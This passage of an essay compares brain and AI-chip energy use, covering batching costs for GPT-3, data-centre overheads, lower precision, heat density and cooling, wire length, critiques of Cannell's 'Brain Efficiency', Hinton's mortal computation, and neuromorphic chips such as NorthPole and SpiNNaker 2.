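Call the energy of loading all the weights once k, and the number of requests processed together b. Each request also needs energy of its own, m, for its arithmetic and for reading the notes that the model keeps on that conversation. One pass through the model then uses mb + k joules and produces b tokens, one for each request, so:

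energy per token = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

Olin-Ammentorp uses this as a simple model of real servers. The loading energy per token shrinks as the batch grows, but the total energy per token never drops below m.

For GPT-3, k is about 7.6 joules, assuming 350 pJ per 64-bit read. We get m by adding the 0.17 joules of arithmetic to the energy for reading the notes on the conversation. The notes contain two lists of 12,288 numbers per layer for every earlier token, or 4.7 megabytes per token at 16 bits per number. At GPT-3's maximum length of 2,048 tokens, they take up 9.7 gigabytes, and reading them takes 0.42 joules. So m is about 0.6 joules for a conversation of full length and less for a shorter one.

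| Requests together (b) | Energy per token (joules) | Time between a user's tokens (milliseconds) | H100s needed for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 56 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 79 | 4 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 158 | 7 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 263 | 10 |

The times assume the chips work one after another, layer by layer. Real systems often split each layer across several chips so they can all read at once, which is faster but sends more data between them. The energy figures leave out cache traffic and the power chips draw while waiting, so actual energy use would be higher.

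Increasing the batch from 1 request to 8 saves four fifths of the energy per token. Increasing it from 32 to 64 saves about a seventh, makes each user wait over 100 milliseconds longer per token and ties up three more chips. The two parts of the energy per token are equal at about 13 requests (k divided by m), and batches much larger than that save little more. Measurements follow the same pattern. Olin-Ammentorp plotted 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 or its successor, the B200, and found that larger batches lowered the energy per token up to a point and lengthened the delay between tokens.

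Dividing the energy by the 174 billion multiply-and-adds gives 47 pJ per operation with a single user and about 4 pJ with 64 users. Mamaluy and colleagues put whole GPU and TPU systems at 10 to 100 pJ per operation, so the simple model gives about the right size for a chip limited by its memory. An "energy per operation" for a language model is hard to interpret without the batch size.

Reading a long prompt takes less energy per token than writing a reply, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens in one pass, and they share the energy of loading the weights just as tokens in a batch do. Training spreads that energy over even more tokens. In the setup that Mamaluy and colleagues describe, 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens pass through the model together, so each weight is used for about a million tokens before its value changes.

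An accelerator's best efficiency figures depend on batching, which means serving dozens of people at once. The same chip running the same model for a single user at home could use ten times as much energy per token. A brain can't batch, because it has only one stream of experience to process, and it would gain nothing from batching because its weights are already in place.

### Losses above the chip

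Demand for a chatbot rises and falls through the day, and an operator needs enough servers for the peak. The 2025 update of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* assumes that AI servers answering users will average only 20% of their maximum computing level by 2030. Servers used for training run at about 80%. An idle AI server still draws about 20% of its rated power.

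If a server draws its full rated power when busy and 20% of that when idle, its average draw at 20% utilisation is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.36 of the rating. Idling then takes 44% of its electricity, and each answer uses 1.8 times as much energy as it would on a server that was always busy. For a training server, which is busy more of the time, the same calculation gives an increase of only 5%.

These inputs are uncertain. The 20% idle figure comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, but some industry experts told the Berkeley researchers that it could be as high as 50% in commercial use, because operators keep servers ready to answer quickly. At 50%, the penalty for answering users would be threefold. The utilisation figures come from conversations with people in the industry, and the researchers found no measurements to check them against.

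Servers also receive only part of the electricity a data centre draws. Engineers measure the overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. Berkeley estimates that American facilities serving AI had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024, so cooling and power delivery took about 13% of their electricity. The average for all data centres was 1.45. Network equipment between servers used a further 4.5% of the electricity in American data centres that year.

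Delivering power to the chip is also difficult. A chip that uses 700 watts at 0.7 volts needs a current of 1,000 amperes, several times what a house draws, and each step that lowers the grid's high voltage for the chip loses some energy as heat.

Training runs also waste energy when chips fail. Thousands of chips work in step, so when one fails, the others stop. The operator then restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and repeats everything the cluster did after saving it. If 16,000 chips each failed once in five years, some chip would fail every 2.7 hours. With a checkpoint every 20 minutes and a six-minute restart, each failure would lose about 16 minutes on average, or a tenth of the run. Jouppi considers silent errors worse than failures. When a chip returns a wrong number without warning, the operator has no reason to go back to the last good checkpoint.

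Nvidia estimates that of every 100 megawatts a representative AI data centre draws from the grid, 20 go to facility overhead, 10 to losses in the racks, and 10 to failures, restarts and checkpointing, which leaves 60 for AI. Cawley (2026) reported the estimate in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*.

Nvidia published the budget to promote software that recovers some of the missing power, so it had a reason to make the losses look large. The 20 megawatts of facility overhead corresponds to a PUE of 1.25, compared with Berkeley's 1.145. Nvidia gives the same 1.25 for data centres using its Blackwell chips, but 1.1 for those using the newer Vera Rubin, which would cut the overhead to 9 megawatts. The 10 megawatts for failures is also partly lost capacity rather than lost energy, since halted chips draw less power than busy ones. But the budget also understates some losses.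 It counts the remaining 60 megawatts as all doing AI work, although much of that power goes to moving weights around, and it omits servers idling at night.

The energy drawn from the grid is about 1.7 times the chips' energy in Nvidia's budget. Mamaluy and colleagues use a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Berkeley's assumptions imply a factor of about 2.1 for servers that answer users, mostly because of idling, and 1.2 for a training cluster. None of these factors would change an order-of-magnitude comparison with a brain, but the choice of batch size could.

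### What lower precision and newer chips have saved

Shorter numbers save energy in both multiplying and fetching data. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so halving the length of the numbers cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. It also halves the number of bits the chip has to fetch. For GPT-3, storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve k.

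Supercomputers have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, because errors in a long physical simulation can build up. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers. Google designed its second AI chip, the TPUv2, to multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits. Jouppi reports that this gave the same results as Google's existing software, with smaller multipliers. Most of the 170 accelerators in Olin-Ammentorp's survey perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, and those that approach or pass that level tend to use 8-bit or 4-bit integers. Nvidia reports that its 4-bit format does more work per watt than its 8-bit one at equal accuracy. Shorter numbers can make a model's answers worse, though, and Jouppi warns that one mistake in a billion can make the news when a product is widely used.

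Precision also changes the comparison between Frontier and the brain. Frontier's fifty billion operations per joule are 64-bit operations. Nvidia rates the H100 at a peak of about 34 trillion of those per second, which at 700 watts is 21 pJ each, almost the same as Frontier. At 16 bits, the H100's rated peak is 990 trillion per second, or 0.7 pJ each, about 28 times as efficient as Frontier at 64 bits. Using the 16-bit figure in Madhavan's comparison would reduce the brain's advantage from a factor of a million to about 35,000. This estimate excludes the energy used by the rest of the server and assumes that memory can supply data fast enough.

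Better hardware has also reduced the energy per operation. *Ovonic switches enable energy-efficient dendrite-like computing* (2025) compares three generations of Nvidia chips and gives 290 pJ per operation for the K20 of 2012, 75 for the V100 of 2017 and 20 for the H100 of 2022. That is a fourteenfold improvement, or a doubling of efficiency about every two and a half years. The paper also gives 2,071 pJ for an ordinary Intel processor from 2012, seven times as much as the K20. General-purpose processors use most of their energy fetching instructions and moving numbers in and out of small memories. Google's chips avoid much of this by passing numbers directly from one multiplier to the next across a 256 by 256 grid. According to Jouppi, this lets them reuse each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per calculation by more than ten times.

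Nvidia claims a far larger gain, a millionfold rise in AI output per megawatt over six generations of its chips. Energy per operation does not appear to have fallen by nearly that much, so most of the gain would have to come from lower precision, larger batches, faster memory and better software. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* credits software with raising performance per watt on one model, DeepSeek V4, by up to five times in a month.

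Google Cloud's figure for its Ironwood chip, based on data from January 2026, is more modest, at 3.7 times less carbon per operation than the TPU v5p. This figure includes manufacturing emissions, so it doesn't measure energy directly. The TPU v5p had improved on its predecessor by only 1.2 times.

Demand has grown faster than efficiency. Berkeley estimates that American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) in 2024, 14% more than the year before, and will use 649 in 2030.

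## Why the brain is compact and slow and the chip flat, fast and hot

A chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the brain does the same with the energy in its glucose. Power density, the power released per unit of volume or surface area, affects how hard that heat is to remove more than the total power does.

A 1.4-kilogram brain has a volume of about 1.35 litres and uses 20 watts, or about 15 watts per litre. The H100's die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, has an area of 814 square millimetres (Nvidia, 2022). Dies of this kind are about 0.8 millimetres thick, so its volume is roughly half that of a sugar cube.

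| | Brain | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 W | 700 W |
| Volume | 1.35 litres | 0.65 millilitres |
| Power per litre | 15 W | about 1 million W |
| Surface | about 590 cm² (as a smooth ball) | 8.1 cm² (one face) |
| Power per cm² of surface | 0.034 W | 86 W |

The chip's power density is almost 70,000 times the brain's by volume and about 2,500 times by surface. The 700 watts include the memory beside the die, which uses 100 to 190 watts at full speed if a 64-bit read takes 250 to 450 picojoules. The die therefore releases closer to 65 or 70 watts per square centimetre.

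*Engineers Hunt for Ways to Cool Computing* (Philip Ball, Scientific American, 2012) quotes Suresh Garimella, a cooling specialist at Purdue University, who called the heat flowing out of a processor "loosely comparable" to that at the Sun's surface. Each square centimetre of the Sun gives off about 6,300 watts, some 70 times as much as an H100, but a chip has to shed its heat while staying below 100°C.

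### How the heat gets out

Living tissue conducts heat badly. If the brain could lose heat only through its outer surface, its centre would be about 23°C hotter than the outside, which would be fatal. The brain can be thick because blood cools it throughout, passing within a fraction of a millimetre of every neuron. About 700 millilitres of blood flow through an adult brain each minute, enough to carry off 20 watts while warming by less than half a degree.

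Heat usually leaves a chip through one flat face, into a metal block cooled by air or water. Silicon conducts heat about 250 times as well as tissue, so the temperature falls by only about 5 degrees across the H100's die. Silicon also works at temperatures that would kill brain tissue. Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, uses water that enters at 45°C, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Outdoor air can usually cool water that warm without refrigeration. Heat flows faster when the temperature difference is larger, and a chip at 80°C is 35 degrees hotter than this coolant, while the brain is only a few tenths of a degree hotter than its blood.

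Chips have kept getting hotter. Nvidia's Rubin processor reportedly draws 2.3 kilowatts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*). Its two dies are each nearly as large as manufacturers can print, which works out to about 140 watts per square centimetre. Removing that heat with water that warms by 10 degrees takes 3.3 litres a minute, nearly five times the brain's blood flow.

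According to Ball, heat transport occupies as much as 96% of a computer's volume, communication 1%, and logic one-millionth of one per cent. In the brain, energy supply and heat transport together take 10%, communication 70% and computation 20%. These figures are rough. In Scientific American's *How IBM Is Making Computers More Like Your Brain. For Real*, Bruno Michel, who led IBM's work on cooling, puts the processors' share a hundred times higher and the brain's computing share at 40%. In both accounts, most of a computer is cooling equipment and air.

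### Why engineers stack memory more readily than logic

Stacking layers of logic would bring a chip's parts closer together, but the heat from every layer would have to leave through the same face. Two stacked H100 dies would need to shed about 170 watts per square centimetre, and ten would need to shed about 860. The lower layers would also be hotter than the upper ones, because their heat would have to pass through the layers above.

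Memory releases much less heat because most of its cells sit idle at any moment. An H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each with several layers of memory chips. At full speed each stack releases 20 to 37 watts over a little more than a square centimetre, so each layer adds only a few watts per square centimetre. The logic die releases roughly twenty times as much over the same area. But memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away faster when the chip is hot.

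Manufacturers therefore place the memory stacks beside the processor (van Gerven, 2025, *Imec halves peak temperatures in 3D HBM-on-GPU AI chips*). Imec (2025), a Belgian chip research institute, found that a processor with four stacks directly on top would reach 140.7°C during AI training without countermeasures, and that a set of design changes could lower this to 70.8°C.

One of those changes, halving the processor's clock rate, slowed training by only 28%, according to TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators*. If arithmetic alone had limited the speed, it would have fallen by half, so the processor must have been waiting for data part of the time. Lowering the clock rate to bring memory closer may therefore be worthwhile. The brain goes much further in the same direction. It runs slowly and keeps memory and computation together throughout its volume,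 which is possible because each cubic centimetre releases only about 15 milliwatts.

### The length of the wires

Short connections save energy and time in both machines. On today's chips, carrying 64 bits across a die 28 millimetres wide takes 40 to 80 picojoules. Moving one bit one millimetre therefore takes 22 to 45 femtojoules, which is 500 to 1,100 times the energy of switching one transistor. Around 2011, Ruch, Brunschwiler and colleagues at IBM's Zurich laboratory put the ratio for a one-millimetre wire at a little over ten, up from about one 25 years earlier. Transistors have shrunk while chips have stayed the same size, so a wire now spans many more transistors than it used to.

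A block of circuits also needs room for its connections to the outside. Under Rent's rule, a block of g circuit elements needs about t × g^p of these connections, where t and p are constants and p is often above one half. The edge of a flat block grows only as g^0.5, so when p is above one half, the connections eventually outgrow it. The surface of a solid block grows as g^0.67, which leaves more room. Ruch and colleagues attribute part of the delay in fetching data from main memory, which takes hundreds to thousands of clock cycles, to this shortage of connections. Power makes the shortage worse, because a fast chip uses more of its pins for current than for signals.

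The brain's wiring is much shorter because its synapses fill a volume instead of a flat sheet. If the brain has 200 trillion synapses, each has on average a cube of space about 1.9 micrometres wide. Spread out in a single layer at the same spacing, the synapses would cover a square 27 metres on a side, about 240 times as wide as a cube holding the whole brain. A spike on the fastest kind of axon would take a quarter of a second to cross that square.

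*Making BREAD* (Krichmar, Severa and colleagues, 2019) describes a second way the brain saves wiring, which is to keep most connections local and run few between distant regions. A small number of long fibres link the local clusters, so any two neurons are only a few connections apart. Even so, white matter makes up about half of the human brain. Thinner fibres would take up less space but carry spikes more slowly, because the speed of a spike in a myelinated axon rises roughly in proportion to the axon's diameter. An axon twice as fast takes up about four times the volume, which pushes everything else further apart.

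Ruch and colleagues wanted to pack computers like the brain, stacking the chips and using a single fluid to cool and power them, as blood does. They hoped to fit a petaflop (10^15 operations per second) into the space of a desktop PC. By 2012 their fluid cells delivered less than one watt per square centimetre, a hundredth to a thousandth of what processors needed. A single H100 chip instead reaches a petaflop on a flat die with 16-bit numbers, although it would take about 30 of them to do so with the 64-bit numbers that supercomputer builders used.

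### Slow signals and fast clocks

The fastest axons carry spikes at about 100 metres per second, and few neurons can fire more than 1,000 times a second. The clock in a modern accelerator ticks more than a billion times a second, and a signal in a good cable travels at half the speed of light or more. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that digital hardware is about a million times faster in both signal speed and steps per second. Cannell points out that the fastest signals in both the brain and digital hardware can therefore travel about 10 centimetres in one time step.

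These are top speeds, and typical ones are much lower. Thin axons without myelin carry spikes at around a metre per second, so a signal takes around 10 milliseconds to travel a centimetre. On a chip, the resistance of the tiny wires slows signals to a small fraction of the speed of light, and crossing an H100 takes perhaps two to four clock cycles.

A person can recognise a complicated image in a tenth of a second to a second. If each stage of processing takes 10 milliseconds, as Cannell assumes, there is time for only ten to a hundred stages in a row. GPT-3 has a similar number of layers, 96. Its chips' clocks are a million times faster than a neuron, but it would write only about 18 tokens a second for a single user, perhaps five times the pace of human speech, because the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for weights.

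Cannell attributes the brain's slowness to energy constraints. He argues that low voltage can't be the cause, because by a standard formula for transistor speed, even a circuit running on the brain's 70 millivolts could switch millions of times a second. But neurons don't have transistors, which weakens this argument. They signal with proteins that change shape and chemicals that drift across a gap, and both processes take a large fraction of a millisecond. This chemistry would limit the brain's speed even if energy were unlimited, though faster chemistry might have evolved if the benefits of speed had justified the extra energy use.

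### What a thousandfold speed-up would do

A brain with the same circuits running a thousand times faster would use 15 to 20 kilowatts. It would fire a thousand times as many spikes per second, each using as much energy as before. Maintaining its neurons' resting voltages would also take more energy, because a membrane that responds faster leaks more current, so its pumps have to work harder. Only housekeeping might use the same energy as before.

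If the brain used 20 kilowatts, it would release 34 watts per square centimetre of its outer surface, a little less than half the figure for an H100. But at its present flow, the blood would heat up by more than 400 degrees. Keeping the rise to half a degree would take about 700 litres of blood a minute, whereas a resting heart pumps about five. The brain would also burn 110 kilograms of sugar a day.

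None of this rules out a machine that runs a thousand times as fast as the brain. It would release 20 kilowatts, which water warming by 20 degrees could carry away at about 14 litres a minute, and engineers already cool racks that draw more. A millionfold speed-up would be much harder to cool, because it would release 20 megawatts in 1.35 litres, or five times the Sun's power per unit of surface. Cannell starts from 10 watts instead of 20 and gets 10 kilowatts and 10 megawatts for the two speed-ups.

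### A large memory read slowly or a small one read fast

Suppose a machine has a fixed amount of power for reading its memory. That power and the energy needed to read each bit determine how many bits it can read per second. The machine can spread those reads over a large memory, reading each bit rarely, or concentrate them on a small memory, reading each bit often. According to Cannell, the brain does the first and the digital chip does the second.

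The H100 shows the trade-off within one device. It can read the whole of its high-bandwidth memory about 41 times a second. If its arithmetic units ran at full speed and used a new 16-bit weight for every multiplication, the chip would have to read that memory about 300 times as fast. Only its registers can supply data at roughly that rate, but they hold 34 megabytes, so the chip would have to read all of them 30 million times a second.

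Cannell estimates that the brain has 200 trillion synapses, each storing about 5 bits (125 terabytes in total) and active about once every two seconds. On those figures, the brain uses about 60 terabytes of stored connection strengths per second, nearly 20 times what the H100's main memory can deliver, on a thirty-fifth of the power. The synapse count and activity rate are both uncertain, but the memory is certainly large and the rate low.

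Holding 125 terabytes would take about 1,600 H100s. They would have far more arithmetic capacity than one simulated brain could use, so an operator would run many copies at once, which is batching on a larger scale. Cannell, counting in older chips, estimated about 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 copies. In the discussion below *Brain Efficiency*, a reader objected that computers have bigger energy budgets, so they can run faster. Cannell replied that a million GPUs would run a million copies at ordinary speed, not one copy at a thousand times the speed.

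Extra power can make replies faster, because an operator can divide the same weights among more chips. Each chip then has less to read and can finish sooner, until the time spent passing signals between chips becomes the limit. GPT-3's 174 gigabytes of weights would fit into the caches and registers of about 2,100 H100s, with no need for the slower memory. For customers who want fast replies, Nvidia now sells chips designed by Groq, which keep weights in on-chip memory, alongside its Rubin processors. The faster reply uses more hardware, and much more of it sits idle.

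Cannell favors a large, slow memory because a learner has to store what it has experienced. He estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits in a lifetime, after compression, and notes that the synapses can store about the same amount. He doubts that this is a coincidence, but it could easily be one, because he assumes that images compress to a tenth of a bit per pixel, and estimates of the number of synapses differ tenfold.

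### Could a brain be smaller?

Cannell also argues that the brain is 10 to 100 times wider than the minimum its wires and synapses need, partly because of cooling. He uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law to calculate the temperature at which a body radiates heat as fast as it produces it, which rises with the fourth root of the power per unit of surface. For a brain that releases 10 watts through a hundredth of a square metre and has no other cooling, he gets a temperature close to the boiling point of water. At the same power, a brain a tenth as wide would have a hundredth of the surface and be about 3.2 times as hot, at roughly 1,180 kelvin. A brain a hundredth as wide would reach 3,750 kelvin.

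The essay drew enough interest that another forum user posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. One reader had already asked why Cannell used the radiation law, since radiation plays almost no part in cooling brains or chips. Blood and water cool them by contact, and the fluid can release the heat elsewhere. Another reader added that the part that computes can be small while the surface that sheds the heat is large. Human skin is such a surface, and Cannell himself mentions sweating.

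His starting figure is also wrong, because a ball with the brain's volume has about six times the surface he assumed. At 20 watts, the radiation law then gives a temperature of about 5°C, which is colder than the body, so the formula does not predict that a brain of normal size would overheat.

Contact cooling scales differently. When heat flows out through a solid ball, the temperature difference between its centre and surface is proportional to the power divided by the radius. If all the brain's energy went into sending signals over distance, halving its width would also halve the power, and the temperature difference would stay the same. If all of it went into synapses, which use the same energy however close together they are, halving the width would double the difference. The brain falls between these two cases. Half of the energy in Jamadar and colleagues' budget for grey matter goes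 to synapses, so shrinking the brain would greatly increase the density of heat, as Cannell says.

A weaker version of his claim holds for a brain made of cells. A brain a tenth as wide would have a volume of 1.35 millilitres. If it used the same power, it would still need 700 millilitres of blood a minute, or nearly nine times its own volume every second. The real brain takes two minutes to receive its own volume of blood. Capillaries can't be much narrower than a red blood cell, so they would crowd out the neurons. An engineered device could use larger temperature differences and faster pumps. One reader calculated that water moving at 100 metres a second through branching pipes could remove 400 megawatts, although this would need a tonne of water every second and the pipes would take up space.

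### Growing a brain and printing a chip

A brain has to work while it is being built. It starts as a few cells that divide, migrate and send out fibres, with the blood supply growing alongside. Tissue grows naturally in three dimensions because each cell builds its own surroundings. The cells also replace their proteins continually, which uses energy but lets a neuron last for a century. The adult brain makes few new neurons, but it can lose many and keep working.

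An animal has to be able to feed its brain at every stage. Natural selection favored animals that survived and reproduced on limited food, and a 40-watt brain would have required more hunting and gathering every day. A baby's head also has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and the human brain at birth is less than a third of its adult weight. Anthropologists disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply limits a newborn's size.

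Chip factories print on flat discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. A machine projects a pattern of light onto the disc, chemicals etch or deposit a layer, and the process repeats dozens of times. The light has to stay in focus, so the surface must be extremely flat. The machine can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once, according to Readly (2024), a digital magazine service. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, is close to that limit, and about 60 of them fit on a disc. To exceed the limit, Nvidia joined two dies in Blackwell and again in Rubin.

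A finished chip can't grow replacement parts, so designers include spares. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells the chip with 132 switched on, so a die with a few faulty blocks is still usable.

Chips also run hot because the hardware costs far more than the electricity. An H100 has sold for roughly $30,000, and running it at 700 watts for five years would add about $2,500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner has paid for the silicon whether or not it is in use, so it makes sense to run it as fast as the cooling allows, even when a slower clock and a lower voltage would use less energy per operation.

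One of Cannell's readers compared this with birds and aeroplanes. Birds travel further per calorie, but a plane gets from London to New York sooner, and its fuel is cheap. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) similarly compares a large AI system to a Boeing 747, which no ordinary person can afford, and uses the carrier pigeon as an example of what biology still did better until drones arrived.

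Electricity has begun to matter more as data centres run short of it. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia presented Rubin's specifications for a 100-megawatt site instead of a single chip, and said that tokens per watt and time to the first token now matter more than raw FLOPs, because the goal is revenue. But competition still pushes the power use of individual chips up. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia raised Rubin's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts to keep it clearly faster than AMD's rival chip, which is expected to draw about 1.7 kilowatts.

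## What exact digital copying costs, and what brain-like chips achieve

Any two H100s running the same program on the same weights give practically the same answers, although no two chips are physically identical. Designers achieve this by treating every voltage as a 0 or a 1 and ignoring small differences. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that this uniformity, which brains lack, takes a lot of energy but lets computers copy learned weights exactly from one machine to another.

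### Mortal computation

Hinton made the argument at the end of his 2022 paper on the Forward-Forward algorithm, a learning method. Kleiner (2024) quotes the main passages in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*. Hinton calls the knowledge in a digital network immortal because anyone with a copy of the weights can run them on another machine after the first one is destroyed. He calls a computation mortal when the system has learned to use the quirks of its own hardware, because its weights are then useless in any other device and the computation "dies with the hardware".

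In the abstract of a talk the following year, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), he wrote that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but in return can run exactly the same model on different machines. Computers that learn what to do have less need for this ability, he argued, so engineers could build them from very low-power analog circuits.

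An analog circuit represents a number by the size of a voltage or current, as Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, so a single resistor can multiply two numbers. A wire that collects the currents from many resistors adds the products. A digital chip needs thousands of transistor switches for one multiplication and addition. But analog resistors differ slightly from one another, so the same weights give different answers on different chips.

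This variation makes learning harder. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The calculation needs the exact equation for every step, and nobody has those equations for a chip full of slightly different resistors. The Forward-Forward algorithm instead runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data, such as a picture with the wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own weights to make its activity high for the real example and low for the false one, without any information about how the other layers work. On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton's network misread about 1.4%, close to the result with backpropagation, but it needed about three times as many passes through the data. Hinton wrote in 2023 that backpropagation scales much better than any method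 yet found for analog hardware.

A mortal system can pass on its knowledge only by teaching a second system to imitate its outputs. Digital copies can merge what they learn. Thousands of machines with the same weights can each process different text and calculate how the weights should change, then all apply the average change. This works only if each weight does the same job in every machine. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton put digital networks' advantage over people in sharing information at "millions of times".

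Olin-Ammentorp cites research estimating that human speech conveys about ten bits per second. At that rate, dictating GPT-3's 174 billion weights at 8 bits each would take roughly 4,400 years, while two computers can copy the same file in minutes. The true gap between people and computers is smaller, because a student doesn't need every weight to learn what a teacher knows.

### How much of the energy gap exactness explains

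Analog circuits save the most energy when the numbers have few bits. In a circuit limited by random electrical noise, each extra bit of precision requires halving the noise relative to the signal, which takes about four times the energy. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore takes about 256 times as much energy, compared with only about four times as much in a digital multiplier. Chirimuuta cites a 1998 analysis by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that reached the same general conclusion, that analog circuits can use far less energy and far fewer parts, but digital circuits are much better at keeping the signal clear of noise.

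Neural networks work well with numbers of only a few bits, and Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that a biological synapse stores about 4.7 bits, so both fall in the range where analog circuits do well. But arithmetic accounts for little of the energy a language model uses. In the GPT-3 example, one token for a single user takes 8.2 joules, of which arithmetic takes 0.17, so analog arithmetic that used no energy would save 2%. With a batch of 64 users, it would save about 24%.

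Most of the 8.2 joules goes to moving weights from memory. Hinton's analog machine would save that energy too, because the resistor that multiplies by a weight also stores it. But a digital chip can also save energy this way, by keeping its memory beside its arithmetic, and still give exact answers. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) explains the energy per token of three language models on recent Nvidia chips using two quantities, the number of bytes the chip reads and the time it takes. For hardware of this kind, exactness explains a small part of the gap with the brain, and data movement explains a much larger part.

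The two are connected, though, because a system that never has to copy its weights can easily keep them in one place permanently. But the operator of a data centre wants to load a new model onto the same chips next month.

Mortality is also a matter of degree. Engineers usually train a network on digital computers and then write its weights into an analog chip, measuring and adjusting each device until its value is close enough. The copy is imperfect, but the network can learn to tolerate the errors. In *Noisy Machines* (2020), researchers trained a network with added noise to imitate a noise-free one, which made it more accurate on imprecise analog hardware. Kleiner points out that Hinton's definition has a weak reading, under which a mortal computation is an ordinary one whose details no outside programmer knows. Measuring a chip carefully enough would then make its knowledge immortal again,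 though nobody can yet measure a living brain that way.

*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) goes further than Hinton and claims that hardware can become more efficient only by using its own physics to do the computation instead of imitating it digitally. Brain-like chips make it possible to test this claim because each kind copies only some of the brain's features.

### Digital memory beside the arithmetic

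IBM's NorthPole chip, announced in 2023, copies the brain only in keeping connection strengths where they are used. Each of its 256 cores stores some of the network's weights next to its own arithmetic units, and only the signals travel between cores. Its arithmetic is digital, and it does not use spikes.

Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM reported in *Science* that its NorthPole chip classified 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia GPU of the same 12-nanometre generation, with a delay 22 times shorter. Both chips ran ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. NorthPole is digital and gives exact results, so a large gain is possible without mortal hardware.

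NorthPole's arithmetic is not unusually efficient. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 2.7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. By Nvidia's ratings, an H100, helped by a much newer manufacturing process, reaches about 2.8 trillion at its peak, but it seldom gets near that peak when serving one user.

In 2024, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. Together, the cards drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens a second, or about 24 millijoules per token. Each user's tokens arrived less than a millisecond apart. IBM advertised 73 times the energy efficiency of the fastest GPU in the comparison and 47 times the speed of the most efficient one, so no single GPU was that far behind on both measures.

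NorthPole has only 192 megabytes of memory for its cores, so holding GPT-3's 174 gigabytes would take about 900 chips, which would draw around 67 kilowatts. The chip also can't train a network, so other machines have to do the most energy-intensive part of the job.

### Chips that work with spikes

A neuromorphic chip copies features of nervous tissue, most often spikes. A silent neuron sends nothing and creates no work for the neurons it connects to, so a network with little activity should use little energy. This doesn't help on ordinary hardware, because GPUs are good at multiplying full grids of numbers and bad at skipping scattered ones. In *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), researchers ran a spiking language model with 194 million weights on an Nvidia gaming GPU, and it used roughly 2.8 joules per token. GPT-2, a conventional model of about the same size, used 0.9 joules and ran four times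 as fast. The figures are rough because the researchers read the GPU's power only once after each run, but the spiking model was clearly worse.

SpiNNaker 2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, is a digital chip for this kind of work. It has 152 small processors, each with 128 kilobytes of its own memory. The processors send each other short messages when something happens. The whole chip draws between 0.24 and 2.2 watts. Scholze and colleagues compared it with Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, on single layers taken from ordinary neural networks.

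| Layer | Energy, SpiNNaker 2 (mJ) | Energy, A100 (mJ) | How much slower SpiNNaker 2 was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected | 0.064 | 1.3 | 9 times |
| Larger fully connected | 0.76 | 2.6 | 39 times |
| Convolution 1 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 57 times |
| Convolution 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 100 times |
| Matrix multiplication 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 265 times |
| Matrix multiplication 2 | 17 | 4.2 | 720 times |

SpiNNaker 2 used a twentieth of the A100 GPU's energy on the smallest layer and four times as much on the largest matrix multiplication. Fetching data from separate memory chips took most of the matrix layers' running time. When SpiNNaker 2's own memory is too small, it has to fetch data as a GPU does, but over a slower connection. The A100 drew only 107 to 133 watts, well below its rating of several hundred, so it must have been partly idle.

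SpiNNaker 2 does better with programs written for it. Scholze and colleagues report that a recurrent language model used 65 millijoules per inference on SpiNNaker 2 and 1.19 joules on an A100 GPU, 18 times as much, although SpiNNaker 2 took eight times as long. The A100 handled only one request at a time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that energy per token on an H100 fell by a factor of 43 to 47 when the batch size grew from 1 to 64. If the A100 gained anywhere near as much from batching, it would use less energy per request than SpiNNaker 2.

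Idle power can distort the comparison even more. In *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform* (2025), small networks that balance a pole on a cart or swing up a jointed arm used 24 and 32 times less energy on SpiNNaker 2 than on an Nvidia GTX 1650. The Nvidia card can draw 75 watts but drew only a little over 7 during the test, so much of its energy probably went to keeping it switched on. A small, cheap processor would have been harder to beat.

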